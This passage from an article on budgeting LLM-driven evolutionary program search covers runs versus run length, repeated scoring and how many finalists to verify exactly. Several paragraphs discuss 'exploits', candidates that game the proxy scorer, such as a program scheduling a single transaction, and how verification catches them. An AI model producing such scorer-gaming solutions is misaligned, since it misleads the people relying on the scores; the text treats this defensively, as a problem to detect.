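| 10 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| 20 | 2.96 | 2.84 |

Measuring each candidate once is the worst choice in both columns. The best number of measurements per candidate rises from about five to about ten when generating each one uses more of the budget, because it makes sense to learn more about a candidate that took more resources to produce.

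The user also has to decide how to divide the search budget between the number of runs and their length. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran three search methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each method on each task. They then used the logs to calculate the best score to expect from any number of shorter runs. No single division worked in every case. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals and another with 36 runs of 22.

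That contrast is smaller than it looks. Going from one full-length run to the best of forty raised the first method's score only from 26.254 to 26.256, so almost any division would have worked about as well. The choice mattered more on a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, where one method ranked last of the three with a single run but first with forty, and its score rose by about half. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict the best division without first running the full grid.

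Additional runs also find more exploits. On the transaction task, two of one method's 40 runs ended with the program that scheduled a single transaction. Three of those runs chosen at random would have had a 15% chance of including it, but keeping the highest score from all 40 was certain to select it. That method's best division of the full budget, 38 runs of 40 proposals, is therefore partly a way to find the exploit quickly.

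Before increasing the search budget, it helps to know whether the budget is what limits the search. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, distinguish this case from several others: the language model may be unable to write a better program, the search method may never give it the right prompt, the scorer may give good and bad attempts the same score, or the search may already be close to its ceiling. If changing the search method doesn't change the scores, the model is probably the limit. If all the scores are identical, someone has to read the candidates to find out whether they are equally bad or the scorer can't tell them apart. Across more than 760 runs, they found no consistent ranking of language models or search methods, and the simplest method sometimes beat the most elaborate. With only 60 proposals per run, the right combination improved results by 13 to 67%.

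An easy test of evolutionary search is to spend the same budget on independent samples instead. Few researchers seem to do this. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving recommendation and ranking systems that found no reports of a random search with an equal budget.

### How many finalists to pay for

Plant breeders have long faced this allocation problem. They sow many varieties in small plots, then retest the most promising in larger trials, which use land that could have held many more small plots. The statistician William Cochran worked on the theory of such selection in *Improvement by means of selection* (1951). Robinson (1984) later used simulation and numerical integration to compare sequences of trials for official British cereal testing.

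In the simplest version, the first score's errors and the true values are both normally distributed. Suppose that in the 10,000-unit example, generating candidates uses none of the budget. The user measures 5,000 candidates once, measures the best 500 another ten times, and picks the one with the highest average over all eleven measurements. This pick has an expected true value of about 3.5, compared with 3.14 for the best single-stage plan. If generating each candidate uses 10 units, the same plan covers only 833 candidates and reaches about 3.0, compared with 2.90 for a single stage. Generation that uses this much of the budget removes most of the advantage of a second stage, even when the first stage loses few good candidates.

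The same kind of calculation gives the number of finalists. Suppose writing and quickly scoring a candidate uses one unit, an exact check uses 100, and the budget is still 10,000. Each finalist then reduces the number of candidates by 100.

| Finalists | Candidates searched | Average true value of the best finalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 7,000 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3.6 |
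| 80 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 2.5 |

Using anywhere from a tenth to half of the budget for verification gives nearly the same result, so there is little point in calculating the number of finalists precisely. The serious mistakes are putting almost all of the budget into search or almost all of it into verification. The first is easier to make because the proxy score keeps rising as the search continues.

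The higher end of that range works better when the search produces exploits. At the earlier example's rate of one exploit per thousand candidates, a search of 9,000 contains about nine. These take about seven of the ten finalist places and lower the result to roughly 3.1. A search of 7,000 with 30 finalists also sends its exploits to the strict stage, but more than 20 places remain for ordinary candidates, so the result hardly changes.

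The user can run some of the 30 checks during the search. Using three on the leaders after the first thousand candidates would barely affect the final choice. In this example, those three checks would have a somewhat better than even chance of catching an exploit while the user can still repair the scorer and has most of the search budget left.
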